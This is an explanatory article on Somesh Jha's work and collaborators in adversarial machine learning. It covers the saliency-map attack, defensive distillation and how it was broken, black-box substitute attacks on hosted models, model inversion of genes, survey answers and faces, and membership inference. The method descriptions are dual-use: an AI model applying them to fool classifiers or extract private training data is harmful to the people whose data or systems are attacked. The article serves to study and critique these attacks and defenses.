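# Somesh Jha's influence on adversarial machine learning through students and collaborators

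## Somesh Jha, his students and his co-authors

Somesh Jha is a professor of computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on computer security. Since the mid-2010s, much of his research has been in adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can fool, copy or extract private information from systems that learn from data, and how to stop them. He co-wrote several early papers on attacking deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition, with Patrick McDaniel and McDaniel's student Nicolas Papernot, both then at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State). Jha's student Matt Fredrikson and a later Wisconsin student, Varun Chandrasekaran, worked with him on attacks that extract private information from a model or copy the model itself.

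Citation counts are a poor guide to Jha's own influence. Students were usually the first authors, other people had found the basic problem years earlier, and much of the work came from a second group, at Penn State, that Jha did not run. So it matters who supervised whom and who funded the work.

### From model checking to malware

Jha studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi and finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996, according to a biography from IMDEA Software, a research institute in Madrid. His supervisor was Edmund Clarke, a Turing Award winner, according to ThinkND's *Meet the Speaker*. Academic Tree's *Somesh Jha*, an entry in a user-edited family tree of researchers, lists his thesis as *Symmetry and Induction in Model Checking*.

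Model checking is a way of proving that hardware or software has a given property. The checker takes a mathematical description of the system and searches the states the system can reach. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. Real systems have far too many states to search. Jha later received the Computer-Aided Verification award for work on one remedy, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which checks a simplified version of the system and, whenever a counterexample turns out to be an artifact of the simplification, restores enough detail to rule it out.

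Jha joined Wisconsin in 2000 and turned to security. *Barford, Jha named ACM Distinguished Scientists*, a Wisconsin news item from December (Smith, 2014), described his field as security protocols, intrusion detection and malicious code, with privacy-preserving protocols as a recent addition. It did not mention machine learning, although that summer Jha and Fredrikson had published a privacy attack on a model for dosing a blood thinner. Jha's home page, *Somesh Jha*, now lists adversarial machine learning and privacy as his active interests.

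Jha's malware work is probably the best clue to why he moved into adversarial machine learning. Someone who writes malware can rewrite the code until a scanner lets it through, as long as the program still does its damage. Jha co-wrote papers on this in 2007 and 2008, one of which proposed judging a program by what it does. Fooling an image classifier is similar, because the attacker changes the input to get a different verdict while keeping what matters about it.

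### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as pictures by the digit they show or programs by whether they are malware. A deep neural network does this with layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. The network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

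A gradient is the set of numbers that measure how much an output changes when each input changes slightly. Training uses gradients to find good weights. The computer runs examples with known answers through the network, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved a little, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the error. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) explained that an attacker can run nearly the same calculation, but keep the weights fixed and change the input until the network gets it wrong.

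The result is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Papernot and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as an optimization problem. Given a network F, an input X and a wrong answer Y\*, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that F(X + δ) = Y\*. There is usually no formula for the solution, because F is complicated and nonlinear, so attackers use gradients to search for a good approximation.

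A made-up example shows how a small change to an image can reverse a classifier's answer. A simple classifier labels a gray image of 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, as either "7" or "1". The gap between its two logits is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.5. For this image the gap is 4 in favor of "7", which softmax turns into a probability of about 98%. Shifting every pixel by 0.02, down if its weight is positive and up if it is negative, lowers the gap by 784 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 7.84, to −3.84. No pixel has changed visibly, but the probability of "7" is now about 2%. Deep networks are more complicated, but most of their components are close to linear, which is one of the explanations Papernot and colleagues gave for this vulnerability.

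### Why a security researcher starts from a threat model

Machine learning researchers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on unseen test data. That makes sense if the test data and later inputs are independent draws from the same source. Jha (2018) pointed out in a Bangalore tutorial, *Adversarial Machine Learning (AML)*, that an attacker can break both assumptions. Attackers can send unusual inputs, so the source is no longer the same. Once they find one input that the classifier gets wrong, they can send it repeatedly, so the draws are no longer independent. A classifier with 99% accuracy on test data can then be wrong on every input an attacker sends.

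In a January 2024 lecture at Notre Dame, Jha was still telling students that machine learning needs a "security mindset" and that "it's not enough to just look at accuracy" (The Observer, *Wisconsin professor cautions against adversarial machine learning, generative AI*, 2024).

Security researchers want a threat model instead of accuracy, meaning a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, calling a system secure means very little, since almost any system is safe from a weak enough attacker. Papernot and colleagues classified threats to deep networks by the attacker's goal and knowledge. The goals range from lowering the network's confidence to making it assign one particular input to one particular wrong class. The strongest attacker has the training data and the whole network. A weaker one can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and the weakest has a collection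 of past inputs and outputs but cannot choose new ones. They compared the last two to chosen-plaintext and known-plaintext attacks in cryptography.

Most later writing uses a coarser division. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can therefore compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Jha's tutorial added a "grey box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who also knows how the defense works. He also noted that it matters whether the attacker sees probabilities or only the predicted class.

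In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) assumed that the attacker had white-box access to the model. That is often a generous assumption for a company's private model, but they made it because of transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool another. An attacker without access can train a similar network and prepare the inputs on that.

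### Work before 2015

Research on adversarial machine learning predates the work of Jha and Penn State. In the 2018 tutorial, Jha headed one slide "Adversarial Learning is not new!!" and credited Daniel Lowd and Chris Meek. They had worked on spam at Microsoft Research in 2004, when spammers were getting past filters by adding innocent words to their emails. Their 2005 paper treated this as a general problem of learning to defeat a classifier. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues published "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?", which sorted the possible attacks by type. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 how to use gradients to evade a trained classifier.

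Work on adversarial examples for deep networks started with a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, also from 2013. They made changes to images that people could not see, and the network misclassified a vehicle as an ostrich. They also reported transferability, meaning that images altered to fool one network often fooled others. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy attributed the vulnerability to the near-linearity of networks. They introduced an attack that needs very little computation, which moves every input value up or down by the same small amount according to the sign of the gradient.

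Papernot and colleagues cited all of these except Lowd and Meek, and credited Barreno's group with a broad taxonomy of attacks. They contributed a set of threat models specifically for deep networks and a new kind of white-box attack to a field that other people had opened. Goodfellow soon joined them as a co-author on a paper about a black-box attack.

### Who was whose student

Many of the same names recur across the papers, but not all of them are Jha's students. The following account draws on Jha's list of former group members, *Graduated Students and Postdocs*; McDaniel's list of his own, in the curriculum vitae *Patrick Drew McDaniel*; and Chandrasekaran's pages.

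| Person | Doctorate | Supervision | Part in the work with Jha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damien Octeau | Penn State, 2014 | McDaniel; then a postdoc under Jha and McDaniel | Thanked in both 2015 papers |
| Matt Fredrikson | Wisconsin, 2015 | Jha | Co-author of the white-box attack; model inversion |
| Xi Wu | Wisconsin, 2016 | Jha and Jeff Naughton | Co-author of the distillation defense |
| Nicolas Papernot | Penn State, 2018 | McDaniel | First author of the attack and the defense |
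| Z. Berkay Celik | Penn State, 2019 | McDaniel | Co-author of the white-box and black-box attacks |
| Varun Chandrasekaran | Wisconsin, 2022 | Names Suman Banerjee and Jha | Model extraction |

Papernot is the person most often mistaken for a student of Jha's. XPRIZE's biography from those years, *Nicolas Papernot*, also describes him as working with McDaniel at Penn State. He was Jha's co-author, so his later work cannot count as the work of a Jha student. The two 2015 papers' authors were also split between institutions. The attack paper's six authors were Jha, Fredrikson, three people at Penn State and one at the Army Research Laboratory. Fredrikson had just become an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon but still had a Wisconsin email address on the paper. The defense paper had two authors from Penn State, two from Wisconsin (Wu and Jha) and one from the Army Research Laboratory.

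Octeau links the two groups, having been McDaniel's doctoral student and then a postdoc under both professors. Vaibhav Rastogi, who left for Google in 2019, is also on both professors' lists. These ties predate the machine learning papers. McDaniel's grant record includes a shared National Science Foundation project on trustworthy mobile applications, which started in 2011 with Jha and two Wisconsin colleagues, and another on analyzing smartphone applications from 2012. By the time Papernot needed co-authors, the two professors had worked together on phone security for about four years.

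It is less clear whether Jha supervised Chandrasekaran's doctorate. Chandrasekaran is missing from Jha's list, but the list stops in August 2019, three years before Chandrasekaran finished, so the omission proves nothing. In *Varun Chandrasekaran*, an old Wisconsin home page, Chandrasekaran wrote of being "fortunate to work with Suman Banerjee and Somesh Jha". Chandrasekaran's current page at the University of Illinois names the same two professors in connection with the doctorate. Neither page uses the word "adviser". Jha and Banerjee, who works on networks, probably supervised the doctorate together, but Chandrasekaran mentions only working with them.

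Chandrasekaran's curriculum vitae from late 2022 lists 22 papers and manuscripts. Papernot, whom he visited at the University of Toronto in 2019–20, co-authored eleven of them, while Jha and Banerjee co-authored six each. Counting co-authors is a crude measure, but it suggests that Chandrasekaran learned to do research from Papernot at least as much as from Jha.

### The Army and the National Science Foundation

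The Army funded the early experiments. Both 2015 papers acknowledge the Army Research Laboratory's Cyber Security Collaborative Research Alliance, and Ananthram Swami of the laboratory co-wrote both. McDaniel led the alliance's research, and his *Biography* lists him as its program manager and lead scientist from 2013 to 2018. His grant record puts the award at $24.1 million, or $48.2 million with a renewal, and names Penn State, Carnegie Mellon, Indiana and two University of California campuses as academic partners. Wisconsin is not on that list, so Jha seems to have joined this work through McDaniel and not because the Army had picked Wisconsin.

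Jha was one of the organizers of a one-day workshop on adversarial learning, held in Palo Alto on September 14, 2017, and backed by the Army Research Office, which funds university research. *Welcome*, the opening slides (McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues, 2017), lists seven organizers, including Jha, McDaniel and Swami. The speakers included Goodfellow, Papernot and Aleksander Madry of MIT. Jha was scheduled to run a discussion on privacy with Papernot.

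Six of the seven organizers, all except Swami, then joined a much larger project. In October 2018, *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Patringenaru, 2018) announced the University of California San Diego's share in a new center that McDaniel would direct. Penn State put the National Science Foundation grant at $9.98 million over five years and named the other members: Dan Boneh and Percy Liang at Stanford, Kamalika Chaudhuri at San Diego, David Evans at Virginia, Dawn Song at Berkeley, and Jha. McDaniel's own record lists a total of $9.65 million, about $2 million of it for Penn State.

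The center mattered to Jha because it brought security researchers together with learning theorists such as Chaudhuri. She and Jha co-wrote a 2018 paper on the robustness of nearest-neighbor classifiers, and she was also a co-author of the model extraction paper he and Chandrasekaran published in 2020. Jha's tie with McDaniel has grown closer now that they are in the same department at Wisconsin, where McDaniel moved from Penn State in August 2022.

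## Laboratory experiments: an attack, a defense and its defeat

In 2015 Jha and the Penn State group published an attack on image classifiers and a defense against it, and tested both on small networks. About eight months later, two researchers at Berkeley broke the defense with a modified version of the attack.

### The attacker's goals and knowledge

In the attack paper, Papernot and colleagues arranged their threat models in a grid. One side lists the attacker's four possible goals from easiest to hardest, and the other lists five levels of knowledge, roughly from most to least.

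| Side of the grid | Level | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Confidence reduction | The network becomes less sure of its answer |
| Goal | Misclassification | The network gives any wrong answer |
| Goal | Targeted misclassification | Some input, which need not look like anything, gets an answer the attacker chose |
| Goal | Source/target misclassification | A particular input gets a particular wrong answer, such as a 3 read as an 8 |
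| Knowledge | Training data and network | Everything, including how the defender trained the network |
| Knowledge | Network | The layers and all the weights, but not the training data |
| Knowledge | Training data | Data similar to the original, but not the network's design |
| Knowledge | Oracle | The network's answers to inputs the attacker chooses |
| Knowledge | Samples | A stock of inputs and outputs the attacker did not choose |

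In targeted misclassification, the attacker can start from any input. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, had made an image of noise that a network confidently labeled a television. Source/target misclassification is harder because the attacker has to start from a real picture and keep it recognizable, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they altered a picture of a vehicle so that a network labeled it an ostrich. Papernot and colleagues aimed at this hardest goal and assumed an attacker who knows the network but not its training data. They did not consider attackers who tamper with training.

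### The saliency-map attack

The attack starts by computing the network's Jacobian, a table of gradients with one entry for every combination of input feature and class. For an image of 784 pixels and ten possible digits, the table has 7,840 entries. Earlier attacks had mostly used the gradient of the training error, which has only one number per pixel. With the Jacobian, an attacker can see how changing each pixel affects each class and use that to push the image toward a chosen class.

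Papernot and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, with the inputs and output rounded to 0 or 1. When the first input is 1, the gradient for the second peaks sharply around 0.4. Moving the second input from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The output now rounds to 1, but the correct answer is 0 because the second input still rounds to 0.

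Next, the attacker scores every pixel. Let *a* be the change in the target class's output when the pixel gets brighter, and *b* the total change in the outputs of all the other classes. The score is *a* × |*b*| if *a* is positive and *b* is negative, and zero otherwise. These scores form the "saliency map". The attacker brightens the highest-scoring pixels, recomputes the Jacobian for the altered image and repeats until the network outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

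Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so in practice the attack scores pairs. In the paper's example, one pixel has *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.1, and another has *a* = −0.5 and *b* = −6. Each scores zero alone, but their sums, *a* = 4.5 and *b* = −5.9, give the pair a score of about 26.6.

Papernot and colleagues computed these gradients from the logits rather than the probabilities, a choice that turned out to matter a lot for the defense. They did so because softmax made the derivatives so extreme that the scores became less accurate.

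They tested the attack on a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images. For each of 30,000 images, they tried to make the network read it as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Each took less than a second. Darkening pixels had a success rate of 64.7%.

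These changes are visible because every altered pixel goes to full brightness. The paper therefore includes a test on people recruited online. They read 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of pixels changed, and 71% of those with more. People can usually still read the digit, but the test doesn't support the paper's statement that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation", because nobody asked the participants whether they saw anything odd.

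The paper expressed confidence that the method would work on larger networks, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of features. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, could not run it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Each photograph had 299 × 299 pixels in three colors, so searching all pairs would take about 70 billion operations at every step. Without the search over pairs, the success rate dropped sharply. On MNIST, their own attack changed 16 pixels on average to reach a random target, while the saliency-map attack changed 45 or 56, depending on the version. The saliency-map attack therefore showed that changing a few pixels is enough, but its changes were far from the smallest possible.

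### Defensive distillation

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had devised distillation to compress a large network into a small one. The small network learns from the large one's probabilities, which hold more information than the labels alone. For a badly written 7, the large network might give 60% to "7" and 40% to "1", and the small one learns that the two digits look alike.

In the defense paper, Papernot and colleagues kept the procedure but made both networks the same size, since they wanted resistance to attack and not compression. The method depends on a number T, the temperature, which divides the logits before they go through softmax:

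probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here z stands for the logits. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the first class has a probability of 99.3% at T = 1 but 51.2% at T = 100.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run the training images through it and record its probabilities, known as soft labels.
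3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Put the second network into use at T = 1.

The aim was a smoother network, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. Papernot and colleagues showed mathematically that the gradients shrink as the temperature T rises if the logits are fixed, an assumption that was the argument's weak point. After training, the network runs at T = 1, so the benefit has to survive the change back. They expected it to, because changing the temperature doesn't change the weights, but they wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

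The defense looked strong in the experiments. The researchers attacked 100 images from each of two datasets, with nine target classes per image, and let the saliency-map attack change up to 112 features. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% without the defense to 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on normal images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

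They also measured the gradients directly. Without the defense, 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 7,908 with the defense at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network. In hindsight it looks more like a warning that the gradients were too small to compute accurately. They used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds to zero below about 10⁻⁴⁵.

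The researchers also reported a large rise in "robustness", the share of features an attacker must change, from 1.55% to about 14% on MNIST. But this result was less independent than it seems, because they estimated robustness with the saliency-map attack, and anything that disrupted that attack would also raise the estimate.

The paper acknowledged that other attacks might work better and left them to future work. It was much more confident about attackers who know of the defense, arguing that distillation "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers" because it was unclear how an attacker could use that knowledge.

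### Why the defense failed

The following July, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argued in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that distillation had only stopped one attack from finding the adversarial examples, without removing them.

Carlini and Wagner explained that training at T = 100 divides the network's logits by 100 before softmax, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger in order to give confident answers. When the defender then sets T back to 1, the logits reach softmax at full size. In their measurements, the absolute values of the logits added up to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

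A two-class example shows how this affects an attack. If the logits are 5 for the right class and 0 for the wrong one, the wrong class has a probability *p* of about 0.0067. The rate at which *p* rises with its own logit, its gradient, is *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.0066, which is small but usable. Multiplying the logits by 100, to 500 and 0, reduces the gradient to about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The attacker's program then computes a zero gradient for every pixel and stops. Dividing the logits by 100 before softmax restores them to 5 and 0, and the gradient to 0.0066.

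Multiplying the logits does not make the classifier more secure, because it still picks the class with the larger logit. Any change to the image that reverses the order of 5 and 0 also reverses the order of 500 and 0. Researchers later used the term gradient masking for this kind of failure, in which a defense hides the gradients that attacks use but leaves the model's errors in place.

The published saliency-map attack used logits, which do not have this rounding problem, but the defense's designers had switched to probabilities when attacking distilled networks, as they told Carlini and Wagner. The logit version also fails, because it treats all changes in the logits as equally important, even though raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities. It can therefore reject a useful pixel because of a change that does not matter, and larger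 logits make this worse.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack with small changes. They used probabilities computed from the logits divided by T, replaced the product in the score with a difference, and searched single pixels instead of pairs. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The defended network was easier to fool by these figures, but Carlini and Wagner warned that this was "not an entirely fair comparison" because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. The figures support their narrower conclusion that distillation added no security.

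In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring a change to an image: the number of pixels changed, the ordinary Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any one pixel. The basic method looks for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and f is how far the target's logit lags behind the highest of the others, or zero once the target is ahead. The constant c sets how much weight the wrong answer gets against the size of the change, and the program searches for a good value. Since f compares logits directly, saturated probabilities cannot block it.

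All three attacks succeeded on 100% of the distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 images they tried. The size of the changes is better evidence than the success rate, because an attack counted as successful however much it altered the image, and a large enough change can turn a 3 into a real 8. For a random target on MNIST, the average number of changed pixels was 16 without distillation and 19 with it. The defense did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, where the average Euclidean distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Distillation therefore gave some protection, but far less than originally promised.

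They also repeated the temperature experiment. With the old attack, success fell as temperature rose, just as the defense paper had reported. With the new Euclidean attack, the size of the change the attacker needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). The original measurements were therefore sound, but the defense paper had wrongly treated the failure of one attack as a property of the network.

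In any experiment of this kind, a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within a certain distance of the image, which puts an upper limit on the network's robustness. If the attack fails, a better one may still find an example, so the failure proves very little. Guaranteeing that there are none nearby requires proving a lower limit, and Carlini and Wagner noted that every attempt to do so had needed approximations. The 0.45% was therefore evidence only about the saliency-map attack, which had never been presented as optimal.

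### The replies

In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a short report dated July 19, 2016, Papernot and McDaniel tested the defense against the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% on an ordinary network to under 1.5% on one distilled at temperature T = 100. The report fills a gap that the defense paper had acknowledged, but it does not mention Carlini and Wagner or address their criticism.

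Carlini and Wagner found that this attack still failed after they divided the logits by T, and could not explain why. But the attack is a weak test of a defense, because its inventors designed it for speed. Even an ordinary MNIST network output the attack's randomly chosen target class only 42% of the time.

Jha was not a coauthor of that report, but he helped write the paper in which the group itself evaded distillation. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked networks without access to their weights by preparing adversarial examples on a substitute model. The first versions, from early 2016, listed distillation among the defenses that applied to this setting but tested none of them. The version of November 7, 2016, almost four months after Carlini and Wagner's first paper, was the first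 to report evading distillation. It explained the defense's failure as gradient masking. Hiding a network's gradients does little to stop an attacker who can get them from another network.

Carlini and Wagner confirmed the problem using an ordinary network instead of a substitute trained on the target's answers. They made adversarial examples that the ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and nearly all of them also fooled the distilled network. The confidence had to be higher than for transfer between two ordinary networks, so here too distillation made the attack slightly harder.

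Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, then conceded that attackers could evade the defense with adversarial examples made using an undefended model, and that the defense had destroyed gradients "instead of reducing the model's error". The paper, which Jha also did not co-author, proposed a variant that uses T = 1 throughout instead of a high temperature. The first network processes each training image many times while randomly switching off some of its units. If its logits vary a lot between runs, its prediction for that image is uncertain.

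The second network has an extra class for outliers, and the uncertainty determines how much of each label goes to that class. With the paper's settings, the image that produced the most variation gets a label of 90% "outlier" and 10% its true digit, and an image with a third of that variation gets 30% and 70%. This training is meant to make the second network either put altered images in the outlier class or still recognize the original digit.

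Papernot and McDaniel tested the variant only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. The variant's accuracy was 97.28%, against 98.41% for an undefended network, and it labeled fewer than 1% of normal images as outliers. The undefended network misclassified 90.8% to 96.0% of the adversarial examples, depending on which of three attacks produced them. The variant handled a large fraction of these examples when the changes to the images were small, but did worse as the changes grew.

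This time the researchers also checked for gradient masking. If a defense only hides its gradients, examples prepared on another model should work much better than a direct attack. The two did about equally well, which suggests that the variant was not just hiding its gradients. However, an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still produced examples that got past the variant within a narrow range of confidence settings.

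## Attacks that only query a model, and the theory behind them

The saliency-map attack requires the network's weights. Jha and his co-authors also studied black-box attackers, who can only query a model. Such an attacker may want to make the model give a wrong answer, obtain private data about people in its training data, or copy the model.

### Fooling a model through a substitute

An attacker who sees only the label a model picks, and no probabilities, has to get gradients from a substitute model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the published version of the group's black-box paper, described how to train one in a loop:

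1. Collect a few realistic inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on those inputs and labels.
4. Make a new version of each input by moving every pixel up or down by 0.1, according to the sign of the substitute's gradient for that input's label.
5. Add the new inputs to the set and go back to step 2.

Step 4 uses queries on directions in which the model's output is changing. The researchers also tried random noise, but substitutes trained on it failed to learn. Each pass doubles the training set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six passes. The attacker then makes adversarial examples against the substitute and relies on transferability to fool the target.

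The first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on its customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST images and got back a network with 94.97% accuracy whose design they could not see. They started one substitute from 150 other MNIST images, and MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the resulting adversarial examples. They started another from 100 digits they drew with a laptop trackpad. This substitute classified only 67% of MNIST digits correctly, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it, so an attacker does not need an accurate substitute.

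After 800 queries, models hosted by Amazon and Google misread 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered digits. The attack did not cause all of these errors, since the models already misread about 8% of unaltered digits. The attack also changed every pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is plainly visible but leaves a digit readable. The researchers reported that the substitute's design mattered little, but in their comparison success ranged from 43% to 76%, and the best substitute had the same design as the target.

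The main limitation is that the researchers had trained all three hosted models themselves on MNIST, so they knew the task, and it was an easy one. They could not see inside the finished models, although Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Attacking a service that a provider has trained on its own data is a harder test. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues drew this contrast in 2018 when they attacked Google's image-labeling service.

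Substitutes are also useful for testing defenses. Papernot and colleagues tried adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. They first trained a network on changes of 0.15 per pixel and attacked it with changes of 0.3. A direct attack succeeded 10.12% of the time, and an attack through a substitute 38.54%. The substitute attack did better even though it used less knowledge of the network, which is a sign of gradient masking. When they trained the network on changes of 0.3 instead, the rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, so the substitute attack does not get past every defense.

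### Inferring genes, survey answers and faces

Fredrikson's work on private data started with warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of their genes, and medical researchers publish formulas that predict the dose. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether someone could run such a formula backward to learn a patient's genes, which they called model inversion.

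The attacker knows the patient's actual dose, some background such as age, height, weight and race, and how common each gene variant is. The attacker puts each possible variant into the formula and compares the predicted dose with the actual one. In a made-up example, the formula predicts 45, 35 and 22 mg a week for three equally common variants, with a standard error of 10 mg. If the patient takes 24 mg a week, the probabilities of the three variants are about 7%, 33% and 60%, so the attacker guesses the third.

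The researchers fitted a formula to 2,644 patients and held back another 853. The attack identified a patient's variant of VKORC1, one of the two relevant genes, with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model built specifically to predict the gene was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. For the other gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which gave 75%.

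They also tested a defense, differential privacy. It guarantees that changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy and usually more noise. At ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about 5% better than the baseline. But in simulated 90-day trials, formulas with an ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk when everyone gets the same starting dose. None of the settings they tried was both private and safe for patients.

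Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) extended the idea in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They used decision trees from BigML, a marketplace for models. These trees classify people through a series of questions. One tree used a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The attacker knows a person's other answers and tries to infer whether that person said they had cheated.

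The reported percentages are easier to judge as head counts. Of 332 respondents, about 57 had admitted to cheating. With queries alone, an attacker identified 14 people as cheaters, 12 of them correctly. An attacker who could download the tree, including the number of training respondents on each path, identified 12 people, all correctly. In a larger survey of 16,127 people, the attacker tried to infer who had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Only 38.8% of the "yes" predictions from the query-only attack were correct. With the downloaded tree, every "yes" prediction was correct, but the attacker found only about 20 of the roughly 2,900 people who had said yes. The paper's headline result of no false positives therefore required white-box access and applied to few people.

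For faces, the researchers trained three recognition models on photographs of 40 people. The attacker knows a person's name and starts from a blank image. The attacker uses gradients to work out how to change each pixel to raise the model's confidence in that name, and repeats this until a face appears. Online workers then tried to pick the person out of five photographs, or say that the person was absent. For the simplest model, which had no hidden layers, they were right 75% of the time overall, and they picked the right person in up to 87% of the cases where that person was shown. Guessing would give less than 20%. The paper also reports nearly 95% for "skilled" workers, but this is somewhat circular because the researchers defined skill partly by accuracy on the same kind of task.

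Most of the face experiments used white-box gradients. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate gradients by changing one pixel at a time and watching the confidence score. The attack took about a minute on the simplest model but would have taken 50 to 80 days on either of the others. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped the attack from producing a recognizable face. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tried to adapt the attack to the rounding, so the result has the same weakness as the original tests of distillation.

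Some later researchers were unimpressed by the faces. *The Secret Revealer*, a 2020 paper that introduced a stronger attack, said earlier attempts to invert neural networks had "failed to produce convincing results".

### Population patterns and leaks about individuals

A more basic objection to model inversion is that the same inference works on patients who were never in the study. If a gene variant lowers the warfarin dose people need, anyone who learns this can guess a patient's genes from the dose, so removing a patient's record would not protect that patient. Experts on differential privacy made the general point in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a 2021 response to a paper about the US census.

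The objection applies to most of the warfarin result. The attack beat the baseline by up to 22 percentage points, but it was only about three points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients. That smaller difference was statistically significant, and it is what shows a leak about the study's own patients. The objection applies less to the survey result, because the white-box attack was far more precise for people in the training data than for people outside it.

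The faces are harder to classify. The attack produces something like an average of what the model associates with a label, not a training photograph. An average for the label "cat" would reveal nothing about any particular cat, but here each label was one person, so even an average face could identify someone. That result depends on how the researchers set up the labels, and it doesn't show that individual training images can be recovered from a model.

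Yeom, Giacomelli, Fredrikson and Jha largely accepted the distinction in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017). They measured an inversion attack's success as its accuracy on people in the training data minus its accuracy on the general population, so a pattern that holds for everyone does not count toward it.

The measured leak is therefore largest when a gene or other attribute has an intermediate effect on the model's output. If the effect is strong enough, the attacker guesses correctly for almost everyone, whether or not they were in the data, and the measured leak falls to zero. If there is no effect, the attacker learns nothing from the model.

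### How overfitting reveals who was in the data

Membership inference is an attempt to determine only whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data had a particular disease. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) showed that attackers could do this using only queries, by training a second model to recognize how the target model responds to records it was trained on.

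Yeom and colleagues set the problem up as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker gets a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker has to say which. The attacker's membership advantage is

P(says "in" | in the data) − P(says "in" | fresh)

The attacker's advantage equals twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. An advantage of 0 means the attacker does no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the attacker is always right. General patterns cannot help the attacker, because both kinds of record come from the same population.

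A simple attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly, and that the record is new if the model misclassifies it. The attack's advantage is exactly the model's average error on new data minus its average error on the training data, which is the usual measure of overfitting.

Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of its training data and 12% of new data, and an attacker guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model is right about it. The attacker says "in" for 98% of training records and 88% of new ones, so the advantage is 0.98 − 0.88 = 0.10. With 1,000 records of each kind, the attacker is right about 980 training records and 120 new ones, or 55% of the total. This is a weak attack on any one person, but it is a minimum, because an attacker who uses more than whether the model is right may do better.

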